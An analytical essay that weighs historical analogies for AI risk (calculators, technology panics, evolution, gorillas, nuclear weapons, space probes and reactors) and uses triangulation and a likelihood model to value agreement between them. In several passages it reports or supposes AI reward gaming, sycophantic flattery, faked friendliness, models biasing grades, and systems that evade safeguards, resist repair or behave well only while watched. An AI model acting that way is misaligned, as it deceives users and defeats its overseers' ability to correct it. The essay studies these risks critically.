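Calculators are the usual evidence for claim 2, that people will adapt to AI with little harm to their skills. Researchers have tested this source case more thoroughly than any of the others. When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. In response, researchers ran a long series of classroom studies comparing pupils who used calculators in mathematics lessons with pupils who didn't.

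*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review, covered 34 such studies. Researchers typically tested pupils before and after, with one or more whole classes as the calculator group. Pupils who used calculators tended to do better at computation, especially when they could also use them in the final test. There was little evidence that calculators helped them understand mathematical concepts.

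*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, a 1986 meta-analysis by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, statistically combined the results of 79 research reports. In every grade except the fourth, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became slightly better at pencil-and-paper work. The effect was about 0.15 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of a hundred to about six places higher. In the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, average pupils who used calculators over a long period became worse at basic skills by about the same amount, possibly because children that age are usually still learning multiplication and long division by hand.

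Aimee Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (2003) combined 54 later studies. When pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests, they gained roughly 0.2 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, depending on the skill. When they used calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, though Ellington found no overall harm. The larger gains are unsurprising, because a test that allows calculators measures what a pupil and a calculator can do together.

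So the calculator case did go roughly as people tell it, but under certain conditions. Teachers kept teaching the underlying arithmetic, and the good results were least certain when pupils had to work alone. For one age group, the critics seem to have been right. The meta-analyses therefore show that schools can use calculators without harm if they teach with them sensibly, which is a weaker claim than that a new tool does no harm however schools use it.

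Calculators were also easy to adapt to because they did a small, bounded part of the work. To find out how many tins of paint a classroom needs, a pupil must measure the walls, leave out the windows, look up how far a tin goes, and realise that the last step is division. A calculator does only the division. Given a photograph of the question, a current AI system can return the whole answer, with the reasoning written out in a schoolchild's style. A pupil who copies this out practises none of the steps.

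An experiment with AI suggests that this difference matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, followed nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than a control group without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the assistant. Other students used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was designed not to reveal answers. They did 127 per cent better than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam.

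This result weakens the calculator analogy but does not refute it. Limiting the AI system to hints confined it to part of the task, and most of the harm went away. Schools may be able to recreate the conditions under which calculators were harmless, but they would have to do so deliberately, because the product can also do the rest of the homework. The meta-analyses give almost no guidance about adults, because a lawyer or programmer who relies on AI every day has no teacher requiring them to work without it.

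### Past panics and what they count

The argument from past panics is about the people who are afraid. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He concluded that the fear of AI was another irrational panic. Baule's advice to school leaders about the rhythm of technology panics is a gentler version of the same argument.

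Andreessen admitted that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. The argument supports only claim 3, that public alarm is weak evidence of real harm. It would support more if someone showed how often past alarms were false.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben explains why panics about technology recur. Orben cites a 1941 study in which Mary Preston reported that more than half of a group of children were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. People later had similar worries about television, video games and social media.

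Orben describes a cycle. A new technology becomes popular, and people worry about what it is doing to society, especially to young people. Politicians come under pressure to act and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the basic questions earlier researchers asked about the last technology. Their research is slow, and before they can give useful advice, another technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

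Orben's account does not quite support Andreessen's argument. In her account, a panic can end because people have found something else to worry about, even if no one has shown that the original fear was wrong. The cycle would also run in much the same way whether a technology was harmless or harmful. That is a good reason to think that the amount of public worry is weak evidence of whether a technology is harmful, but not that the worry is usually false.

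The cause Orben describes is clearly present in AI. Parents worry about chatbots, politicians ask for evidence, and researchers race to study products that have changed by the time they publish. But this doesn't explain every alarm. Some signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction had invented the methods behind modern AI, and others ran the companies that sold it. No head of a radio network gave a comparable warning about crime dramas. Andreessen answers that some of those who call for regulation sincerely believe in the danger, while others hope the rules will protect their businesses from competitors. Self-interest may well motivate some executives, but it is a poor explanation for warnings from academics with nothing to sell, and even a self-interested warning can be correct.

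A list of false alarms also can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the ones that were right. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. The World Health Organization now attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. In 1924, five workers died of poisoning after making the lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers called the additive "loony gas", several places banned it for a time, and prominent scientists warned against putting lead into the air of every city. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban in 1926, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

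Even with the true alarms included, the rate depends on what counts as an alarm. The table lists seven cases. CFCs are gases that damage the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

| Case | Loud public fear early on | Doctor or scientist warned of harm to health or the environment | Serious harm established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | yes | yes | no |
| Radio crime dramas | yes | yes | no |
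| Comic books | yes | yes | no |
| Calculators | yes | no | no |
| Leaded petrol | yes | yes | yes |
| Asbestos | no | yes | yes |
| CFCs | no | yes | yes |

If an alarm means loud public fear soon after a technology spreads, one of five alarms was true, or 20 per cent. If it means a warning from a doctor or scientist, three of six were true, or 50 per cent. The first rate also depends on what counts as harm and which cases are included. Counting the fourth-grade results for calculators as serious harm would raise it from 20 to 40 per cent. Adding three more harmless crazes instead would lower it from 20 to about 12 per cent.

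We can't estimate how often alarms prove false from seven cases chosen to make a point, and they aren't meant for that. But anyone who says that past alarms were nearly always false has also chosen cases, usually without saying so. A collection of old newspaper cuttings about silly fears will include many about bicycles and very few about asbestos, because for decades asbestos worried inspectors and doctors more than newspaper readers. Expert warnings about AI would belong with the warnings about asbestos at least as much as with the fears about bicycles.

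A surviving society's historical record also can't include a technology that wiped that society out. The record would therefore lack a fatal case however great the danger had been.

Past panics still support a modest version of claim 3. Public fear of AI is weak evidence on its own. It is more informative to ask who is giving a warning, what they have seen, and whether they can explain how the harm would happen.

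### None of the sources was an agent

The reassuring sources differ from AI in an important way, because none of them was a goal-directed agent, meaning a system that chooses its own steps towards an end and adjusts when it meets obstacles. A dynamo doesn't look for another route when someone cuts the wire, and asbestos didn't try to evade inspectors, although it killed a great many people.

Present AI systems have this ability to some degree. Companies already sell "agents" that break a task into steps, use other software to carry them out, and try something else when a step fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that unreliability has been a major barrier to making such agents useful for real work. That was a fair description in 2025, but an unreliable system can still be an agent.

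How much this difference matters depends on the claim. It has little effect on claim 3, because people can panic about an agent as easily as about a radio. For claim 1, it may shorten the delay, since an agent could carry out part of the reorganisation that factory owners had to do themselves. It makes claim 2 more doubtful, because a system that can finish a whole task leaves the person less to practise. It matters most for claim 4. Nobody lost control of electricity in the sense that people fear with AI, but electricity could not plan, so this is weaker evidence that people will keep control of a system that can.

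The regulated industries come closest to filling this gap. Steamboat owners, unlike their boilers, had aims, and they resisted rules that cost them money. Governments eventually controlled them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that institutions have long restrained clever agents whose interests differ from the public's. The record is mixed, since the makers of leaded petrol successfully defended their product for half a century. In each case, the regulators were also about as intelligent as the people they regulated and could put them in prison, but neither may be true with a very capable AI system.

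Narayanan and Kapoor reply more directly that AI doesn't have to become an agent that shapes its own future. They use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future, and prescribe how people should treat it. On this view, whether AI remains a tool is largely up to the people who design and use it, who can rely on limits such as the payment caps and logs in the bill-paying example. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

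This is a serious answer, because agency comes in degrees and designers have choices. A company can build a system that drafts a payment and waits for approval, or one that sends the money itself. But the answer depends on engineering and institutions, and the analogies add little support. Electricity stayed a tool without anyone having to keep it one, whereas people would have to choose repeatedly to keep AI a tool, including when the system that waits for approval is slower and more expensive.

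## Put the alarming analogies through the same test

The alarming analogies look better suited to claim 4, that humans will keep control, because two of them involve creatures with their own aims. They still have to pass the same three-question test as the electricity and calculator analogies.

### Evolution and unintended aims

The evolution analogy compares two processes that produce minds. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, separates an outer algorithm from an inner one. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm picks moves based on the screen, while the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. For humans, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one. For a language model, the outer algorithm is gradient descent. It calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's billions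 of parameters, or internal numbers, would affect the model's score, then adjusts the parameters to improve the score.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the inner algorithm can acquire aims that differ from whatever the outer one selects for. They give the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of their book's online supplement. Squirrels that stored nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so selection favoured hoarding. But squirrels needed the habit long before they could have understood winter, so they acquired an urge to hoard instead of a plan for having descendants. People similarly acquired a taste for sugar when calories were scarce and sweet food was a good source of them. Now that people can make sweets and contraceptives, they can satisfy their urges without the results that once made those urges useful.

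This account of the source is sound, with one qualification. Human urges still lead to plenty of reproduction, since there are more than eight billion people. But very few people try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, sperm banks would have more volunteers than they could accept.

Human aims differ from what selection favored for two main reasons. Selection acted on what animals did, whatever their motives. And when human urges evolved, no animal could understand the idea of leaving descendants.

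The first cause is clearly present in AI, because developers mostly reward outputs, and different aims can produce the same output. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that learned to go in endless circles, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chatbots that learned to flatter people during training and went on flattering users who were losing touch with reality. The same training data can fit both the aim of helping people and the aim of winning their approval.

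The second cause is largely absent. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a current language model can define reproductive fitness and represent what its developers want from it. The essay concedes that a model may understand those wishes without sharing them. But developers can at least try to connect a model's behaviour to a concept it already has, which natural selection could not do with squirrels.

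Developers can also intervene. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) notes that no engineer could pause evolution, try some clever test cases and change the process. Quintin Pope, a prominent critic of the analogy, objects to the contraception example itself. He argues that each modern person's brain learns afresh in a world that already has contraceptives, so the example doesn't show a finished mind going wrong when its circumstances change.

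The LessWrong essay proposes dog breeding as a closer match, because breeders choose both the setting and the traits they reward. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Breeders have also had unwelcome results, such as flat-faced pugs that struggle to breathe. But a breeder who notices the problem can choose different parents for the next litter, and the pugs can't prevent it.

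In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but think the difference makes matters worse. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. They argue that this is too little for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way to do this with a small genome was to make them really care about their friends. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, so an AI system could learn to sound friendly in every situation without caring about anyone.

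This is a good answer to the hope that AI will become kind in the way that humans did, but it weakens the analogy. The more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less we can learn about it from contraception, even if the differences are dangerous. The argument then depends on a claim about gradient descent, which researchers can investigate in AI models without the analogy.

The evolution analogy shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce intelligent creatures that pursue many others, because this has happened at least once. But a single case under very different conditions can't show how often training does the same.

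### Gorillas, people and tools

Russell's comparison starts from the undisputed fact that both species of gorilla are critically endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. It is harder to say what gave people so much power over gorillas.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to tools and knowledge rather than biology, and say modern people are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological people. A person with a spear and a person with a logging contract pose very different dangers to a gorilla, even if their brains are the same.

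Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a related account of how humans pulled ahead. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities leap forward and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope argues that for most of evolutionary history, animals learned a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Human abilities grew very quickly once culture allowed people to pass knowledge on. AI developers already train their models on humanity's accumulated writing, so Pope sees no reason to expect a second leap from the same cause.

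*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the exact mechanism never carries over. This objection is too generous to the evolution analogy. If cheap electric power and new factory layouts explain the forty-year delay, we can't simply expect the same delay with AI, and we should treat the human leap the same way. The response's better point is that explaining one event in evolution doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant.

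Tools can't be the whole explanation either. Gorillas have long lived alongside people without learning to make rifles or read books, so people must have needed intelligence to develop their tools. Both causes could apply to AI. Unlike a gorilla, an AI system can read the books, write software and operate other machines. If power comes from tools and knowledge, AI systems could have it too, provided people give them access or fail to stop them from taking it.

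Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have AI as well. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. They admit that in chess the human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like chess. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The gorillas certainly had no human advisers, but AI advisers protect people only if the AI is working for those people. Their reply therefore works only if people have already solved at least part of the problem of controlling AI.

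Another objection is about motives. *The Selfish Machine* points out that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and asks why an AI system without that history would want to dominate anyone. But people endangered gorillas mostly because they wanted meat, timber and farmland, not because they loved domination, which weakens the objection. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe human extinction as a side effect of an AI system's pursuit of something else. Their version of the analogy requires an AI system whose aims conflict with human welfare, but not one with an evolved urge to rule.

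Transformer's *Book Review* asks why humans still keep monkeys around if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The monkeys' survival shows that a more powerful species needn't exterminate the others. It is weaker evidence against Russell's conclusion, because a monkey in a nature reserve depends on human decisions just as a gorilla does. The analogy therefore supports predictions of lost control better than predictions of extinction.

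### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The lesson a writer draws about AI from nuclear history depends partly on which piece of that history they pick. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Some study the scientists who foresaw the atomic bomb before 1945, while others study arms treaties, deterrence or the safety rules for power stations.

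The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but no country has used one in war since 1945. This history shows that rivals will build weapons that could destroy them both, and that they can refrain from using them.

Rivalry caused the build-up, and states now compete over AI too. But Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call the whole competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many peaceful uses. Some call it a "technology race" instead. One model in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. In this model, investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

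The other cause was the physics of nuclear fission, which has no counterpart in AI. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, but nobody can do the same for a future AI system. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The 2023 statement put the risk from AI beside nuclear war, but anyone who thinks the two are comparable in scale needs a reason based on AI itself.

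| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Strong | Strong |
| Catastrophic harm | Demonstrated in 1945 | Possible, but in dispute |
| Purpose | A narrow class of weapon | General, mostly civilian |
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
| Scarce physical input | Uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Copying a finished product | Slow and expensive | Fast and cheap |

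The last two rows support different conclusions. Advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could try to control them as they control material for nuclear bombs. But chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect. Once someone releases a trained model's parameters, others can copy it without repeating the training. Controls on chips would therefore work best before a dangerous model exists.

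Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the match is poor. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they list ways superintelligent AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, ten in all, noting that nuclear weapons can't improve themselves and "don't make their own plans". They also mention ways AI could be easier, since people who really understood what they were building could choose how it worked, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. Kraus objects that the list is just another analogy. One could answer the list by saying that nuclear weapons came from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would come largely from fairly harmless chat assistants. These origins don't prove much either way, since a technology can be far more dangerous than the one it grew out of.

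Narayanan and Kapoor compare accidents with civilian AI to those in nuclear power, where they say local harm led to a backlash in many countries that was strong enough to hold the industry back. That history supports their view if AI accidents are also local and visible. It has little bearing on an AI system that copies itself to other countries, which they treat separately as a misalignment risk.

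### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly try to triangulate with their engineering analogy. In the chapter "A Cursed Problem", they draw on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, each of which illustrates a different difficulty, to argue that aligning a superintelligence is far beyond present human knowledge and skill.

**Space probes** are hard to repair because their faults often appear only after launch, but engineers can still fix some serious faults if the probe receives their commands. In 2024, NASA engineers restored readable data from Voyager 1, more than twenty billion kilometres away, by moving software off a failed memory chip. In 1982, a faulty command from Earth made the Viking 1 lander on Mars lose track of where to point its antenna. Engineers never regained contact, so they could not repair it.

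**Nuclear reactors** can change too fast for people to respond. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Nearly all the neutrons appear at once, but in ordinary uranium fuel about 0.65 per cent arrive later, typically after several seconds. If each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last by less than that fraction, the reaction needs the late neutrons to grow, so operators have time to act. If the growth is larger, the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded after its design and its operators had left too little safety margin.

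Hundreds of reactors have run for decades without an explosion like Chernobyl's. Narayanan and Kapoor use reactor control to support their own view, because people have built narrow automatic systems for the parts that require superhuman speed while keeping control of the whole. Engineers also learned from Chernobyl and modified other reactors of the same design. The reactor analogy therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about speed and narrow margins, but not their point about having a single try, since they accept that people can learn from an exploded power station.

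**Computer security** involves an intelligent opponent, so a secure computer has to withstand whatever an attacker can think of, while a bridge has to withstand only ordinary traffic and bad weather. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Book Review*, a sympathetic account of the book, that an attacker with enough time and resources will find the one case in billions that breaks the system. Here too, the analogy describes its source, computer security, accurately, and people usually get another try. A company that discovers a flaw can send its customers a repair, and most of them will still be operating and able to install it.

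In the cases these analogies draw on, the difficulties are largely separate. Viking 1 had no adversary, the Chernobyl reactor couldn't plan, and most firms recover from being hacked. Engineers cope with each difficulty partly because the others are absent or mild. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would present all of them at once, and that the AI system itself could be the attacker.

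In AI, however, the difficulties depend on one another. A superintelligent system would attack its own safeguards only if its aims conflicted with its developers' aims. The same conflict would give it a reason to prevent repairs, which Viking's antenna did by accident. Its speed would be most dangerous if used to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it. Without conflicting aims, AI could still cause fast accidents, and criminals could still attack it, but developers would usually be able to switch it off and try again. So three different sources support the conclusion, but applying each of them to AI requires much the same premise, that the system's aims conflict with its developers' aims.

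Kraus also questions whether there will be a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could cause an irreversible disaster. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, developers may be able to carry over what they learn. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that the important gap is between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer", and even smooth progress can cross that gap.

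The reply is correct, but small steps still help. If a bridge has carried a 39-tonne lorry, it will probably carry a 40-tonne one, even if the heavier lorry is the first whose driver would die in a collapse. A test with a bicycle would be much less informative. The comparison fails if an AI system behaves well in tests only until it is strong enough to win, because a bridge cannot choose when to collapse.

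### The assumption of an agent that people cannot correct

Most of the alarming analogies depend on advanced AI being a goal-directed agent that people cannot correct in time. Unintended aims matter only if the system pursues them. The gorilla comparison applies only if an AI system uses its power for its own ends, and the engineering argument holds only if the system can defeat attempts to repair it.

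Yudkowsky and Soares defend the goal-directed part. They say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits mistakes. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks should favour this sort of persistence, whether or not the system has feelings. Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI agents that can finish long tasks without help.

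Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI system must come to want things. But in an introduction to a later repost, the reviewer describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests this may be starting to happen. Models gave transcripts positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when they learned that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when a positive grade would. They were apparently adjusting their grades to protect the author. This is some evidence of goal-directed behaviour, though the apparent goal was kind and the behaviour is a long way from a lasting plan.

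Showing that an AI is an agent wouldn't show that it can't be corrected, which is the other half of the assumption. Stockfish defends its queen with great skill but does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that the most worrying designs, agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period, would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. An agent becomes uncorrectable only if it aims to avoid correction and has the means to do so. The animal analogies can't show that AI will meet those conditions, because gorillas never had a chance to train, test or switch off the first humans.

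Several uses of the nuclear analogy don't need the assumption. Hatz argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically possible without a close match between the technologies. Under one proposal based on nuclear deterrence, each state would hold back from seeking dominance in AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Toby Ord, another writer in the review, notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, and concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A similar plan for AI could fail for the same reason. These lessons concern what governments and companies do, so they would still apply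 if every AI system did exactly what its owners ordered.

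## Work out what agreement within a set is worth

The tests showed that the analogies on both sides support less than their users hoped. Each side can still reply that four imperfect analogies support a conclusion better than one does. Whether that is true depends on why the analogies agree. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease, face much the same problem and have worked out rules for it.

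### Unrelated errors, preferably in opposite directions

Epidemiologists often can't run the experiment that would settle a question. Nobody can order a thousand people to smoke for forty years, for example, so researchers compare the results of several imperfect methods instead. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set out minimum conditions for doing this properly:

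- Researchers compare at least two approaches whose main biases are different and unrelated.
- All the approaches address the same causal question.
- Researchers allow for differences in when, and for how long, people were exposed to the suspected cause.
- They name the main biases of each approach.
- Where they can, they say which way each bias is likely to push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

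A bias pushes every result the same way, so agreement between results is more convincing when their biases are opposite, because opposite biases can't both explain the same result. Suppose researchers suspect that something in people's diet causes bowel cancer. If they compare patients with healthy people, the patients may over-report foods they have heard are dangerous, which would exaggerate the link. Comparing the patients with people who have other cancers reduces this problem, but the same food might cause those cancers too, which would hide part of the link. If both comparisons show a link, it is probably real, because the second bias would have made it harder to find.

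Lawlor and colleagues also give a real example, about blood pressure and heart disease. Three kinds of study agreed that lower blood pressure reduces the risk: drug trials lasting 4.6 years on average, studies that followed people for about 13 years, and studies of people whose genes gave them lower blood pressure all their lives. The effect was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. The known biases would have produced the opposite pattern, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the 13-year studies. The length of exposure explained the differences much better.

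Methods can look very different and still share a bias. Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some gene variants have a similar effect. If blocking the enzyme also affects the heart in some way unrelated to cholesterol, a drug trial and a genetic study will both give the wrong answer about cholesterol's effect on the heart, and for the same reason. Lawlor and colleagues would not count the studies' agreement as triangulation.

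The analogies in each set also look more varied than they are. Dynamos and pocket calculators are very different machines, but neither has aims. The comparisons with gorillas and space probes both hold only if people can't correct the AI system.

The rule about opposite directions suggests that each side should most value the analogies whose flaws should have led to the other side's conclusion. For the reassuring side, one example is the steamboat industry. Its owners should have been harder to control than an inanimate machine, but regulation still worked. The alarming side can point to the near-disasters of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons make no plans, so they should be easier to control than a hostile AI, but people still came close to using them by mistake.

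### Four analogies and a shared flaw

Most of the reassuring analogies don't meet the condition of addressing the same question, since only the normal-technology view includes an argument for human control. But if we grant that all four bear on that question, we can work out how much their agreement would be worth. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Here, "safe" means that humans keep control of advanced AI. Each analogy is certain to support the answer "safe" if AI is safe, and has a probability of 0.5 of doing so if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AI is safe than if it isn't, so for one analogy it is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. One analogy supporting "safe" would therefore raise someone's probability that AI is safe from 50 to 67 per cent.

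If the four analogies are independent, we can multiply their ratios to get 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The same person would move from 50 to 94 per cent. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that multiplying requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The second condition is the difficult one here, because it requires that if AI is dangerous, the analogies go wrong for separate reasons.

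Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists got this wrong in the 1950s and 1960s, when they thought they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and other researchers purified it and tried to find out what it did. Most scientists now think the mesosome was an artefact. The evidence had seemed varied, but it depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

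To allow for this, let *f* be the probability that the analogies share a flaw that makes all of them support "safe" whatever the truth. If AI is not safe, *n* analogies can still agree that it is in two ways:

1. The shared flaw is present, with probability *f*, and they are certain to agree.
2. The shared flaw is absent, with probability 1 − *f*, and every analogy happens to go wrong separately, with probability 0.5 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.5ⁿ.

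If AI is safe, they agree for certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.5ⁿ).

The table gives the ratio for several values of *f*.

| Probability of a shared flaw | One analogy | Two analogies | Four analogies | Limit, however many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 6.40 | 10.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.11 | 2.91 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 2.00 |

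In the row for 0.3, a single analogy has a ratio of 1.54, less than the original 2, because the flaw may already affect it. That raises an even chance of safety to about 61 per cent. Four analogies have a ratio of 2.91, which raises the same even chance to about 74 per cent. The second, third and fourth analogies together therefore add slightly less than one independent analogy would.

The limit of 3.33 is 1 divided by 0.3, the probability of the flaw. An advocate could add a hundred more analogies with the same possible flaw without raising an even chance above 77 per cent. Investigating the flaw would be a much better use of time. If the advocate could reduce its probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the ratio for the original four analogies would rise to 6.40.

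Finding one analogy without the flaw would also help. If three analogies may share the flaw and a fourth does not, the ratio is about 2.6 for the three and 2 for the fourth, which multiply to 5.2. That is well above the 2.91 from the same number of analogies.

Agreement should also make us more suspicious that the analogies share a flaw. If we start with an even chance that AI is safe and a 30 per cent chance of a shared flaw, hearing four analogies agree raises the chance of the flaw to about 45 per cent. If they agree and AI is in fact unsafe, there is an 87 per cent chance that the flaw made them agree.

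People may not make this correction without help. *Social influence and informational independence* reports an experiment with 200 participants, who did not adjust for whether the sources of their social information depended on one another. Earlier research had given conflicting results, so the question isn't settled, but this finding would explain why four analogies can feel four times as convincing as one.

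The formula also applies to the alarming analogies, with "unsafe" in place of "safe". Their shared flaw would be the assumption that AI will be an agent people can't correct. Neither side can measure *f*, and 0.3 is only an illustration. The analogies also may not all fail completely when the flaw is present. But treating four analogies as four independent pieces of evidence amounts to setting *f* to zero, which neither set justifies.

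A flaw shared by several arguments doesn't show that their conclusion is false. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that genes are made of DNA. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified material, which could have contained up to 5 per cent protein without anyone detecting it. The objection was reasonable, but the conclusion was right. Similarly, if the reassuring analogies share a flaw, they are a poor reason to think people will keep control of AI, but people may still keep it.

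### When variety fails to help

Philosophers have disputed whether varied evidence always gives more support than repetitive evidence. In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a mathematical model in which it sometimes gives less. They assumed that an unreliable source answers at random, as if tossing a coin. Two matching answers from the same witness are therefore a sign that the witness isn't guessing, which makes both answers more credible. If we begin with little trust in our sources, questioning one witness twice can give more support than questioning two witnesses once each.

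Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. They are usually wrong in the same way each time. In 2011, the physics group OPERA announced that particles called neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have persuaded hardly anyone, because a hidden fault would have produced the same result again. Another group, ICARUS, could provide a much more useful check by measuring neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector. The eventual official explanation was a defect in OPERA's equipment.

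When Claveau changed the model so that a faulty source always errs in the same direction, a second report from the same source added nothing. In one of Claveau's examples, which is close to an argument from analogy, researchers test a drug on animals as stand-ins for people. If the animals have a biological mechanism that people lack, the results will be wrong for people however many animals the researchers test. Similarly, adding another machine without aims to the reassuring set may add no evidence about AI, because all the machines in the set could differ from AI in the same way.

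Claveau's result gives extra analogies even less weight than the formula above, which still counts them a little. The formula allows each analogy to go wrong for its own reasons even when there is no shared flaw, so more analogies can help rule out those separate errors. In Claveau's model, a source without the bias makes no errors, so there are none to rule out.

The revised model still had exceptions when the sources were only partly independent, but only if a source had less than about an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions with much more reliable sources. They separated two kinds of variety. Reports can come from sources that would fail for different reasons, or they can concern different signs that a hypothesis is true.

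In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and a single source has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. Each sign the source reports on appears 33 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. When the source reports that the first sign is present, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 79 per cent. When it reports a different sign as well, the probability falls to 67 per cent. Because two uncommon signs would rarely appear together, the second report makes it more likely that the source gives positive reports whatever the facts. If the source had reported the first sign again instead, the probability would have stayed at 79 per cent.

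The same thing can happen with someone who collects analogies. A commentator who sees a reassuring lesson in the history of electricity may have noticed something important. But if the commentator finds the same lesson in bicycles, comic books, steamboats and the printing press, we should wonder whether they would have drawn it from any piece of history.

Varied evidence can also fail even when the sources are accurate. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent have blond hair and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent for each among the others. A blond hair at the scene therefore makes a murderer from La Jolla more likely, and so does a drop of type A blood. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Together,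 the two clues lower the probability of a murderer from La Jolla from 50 to 33 per cent.

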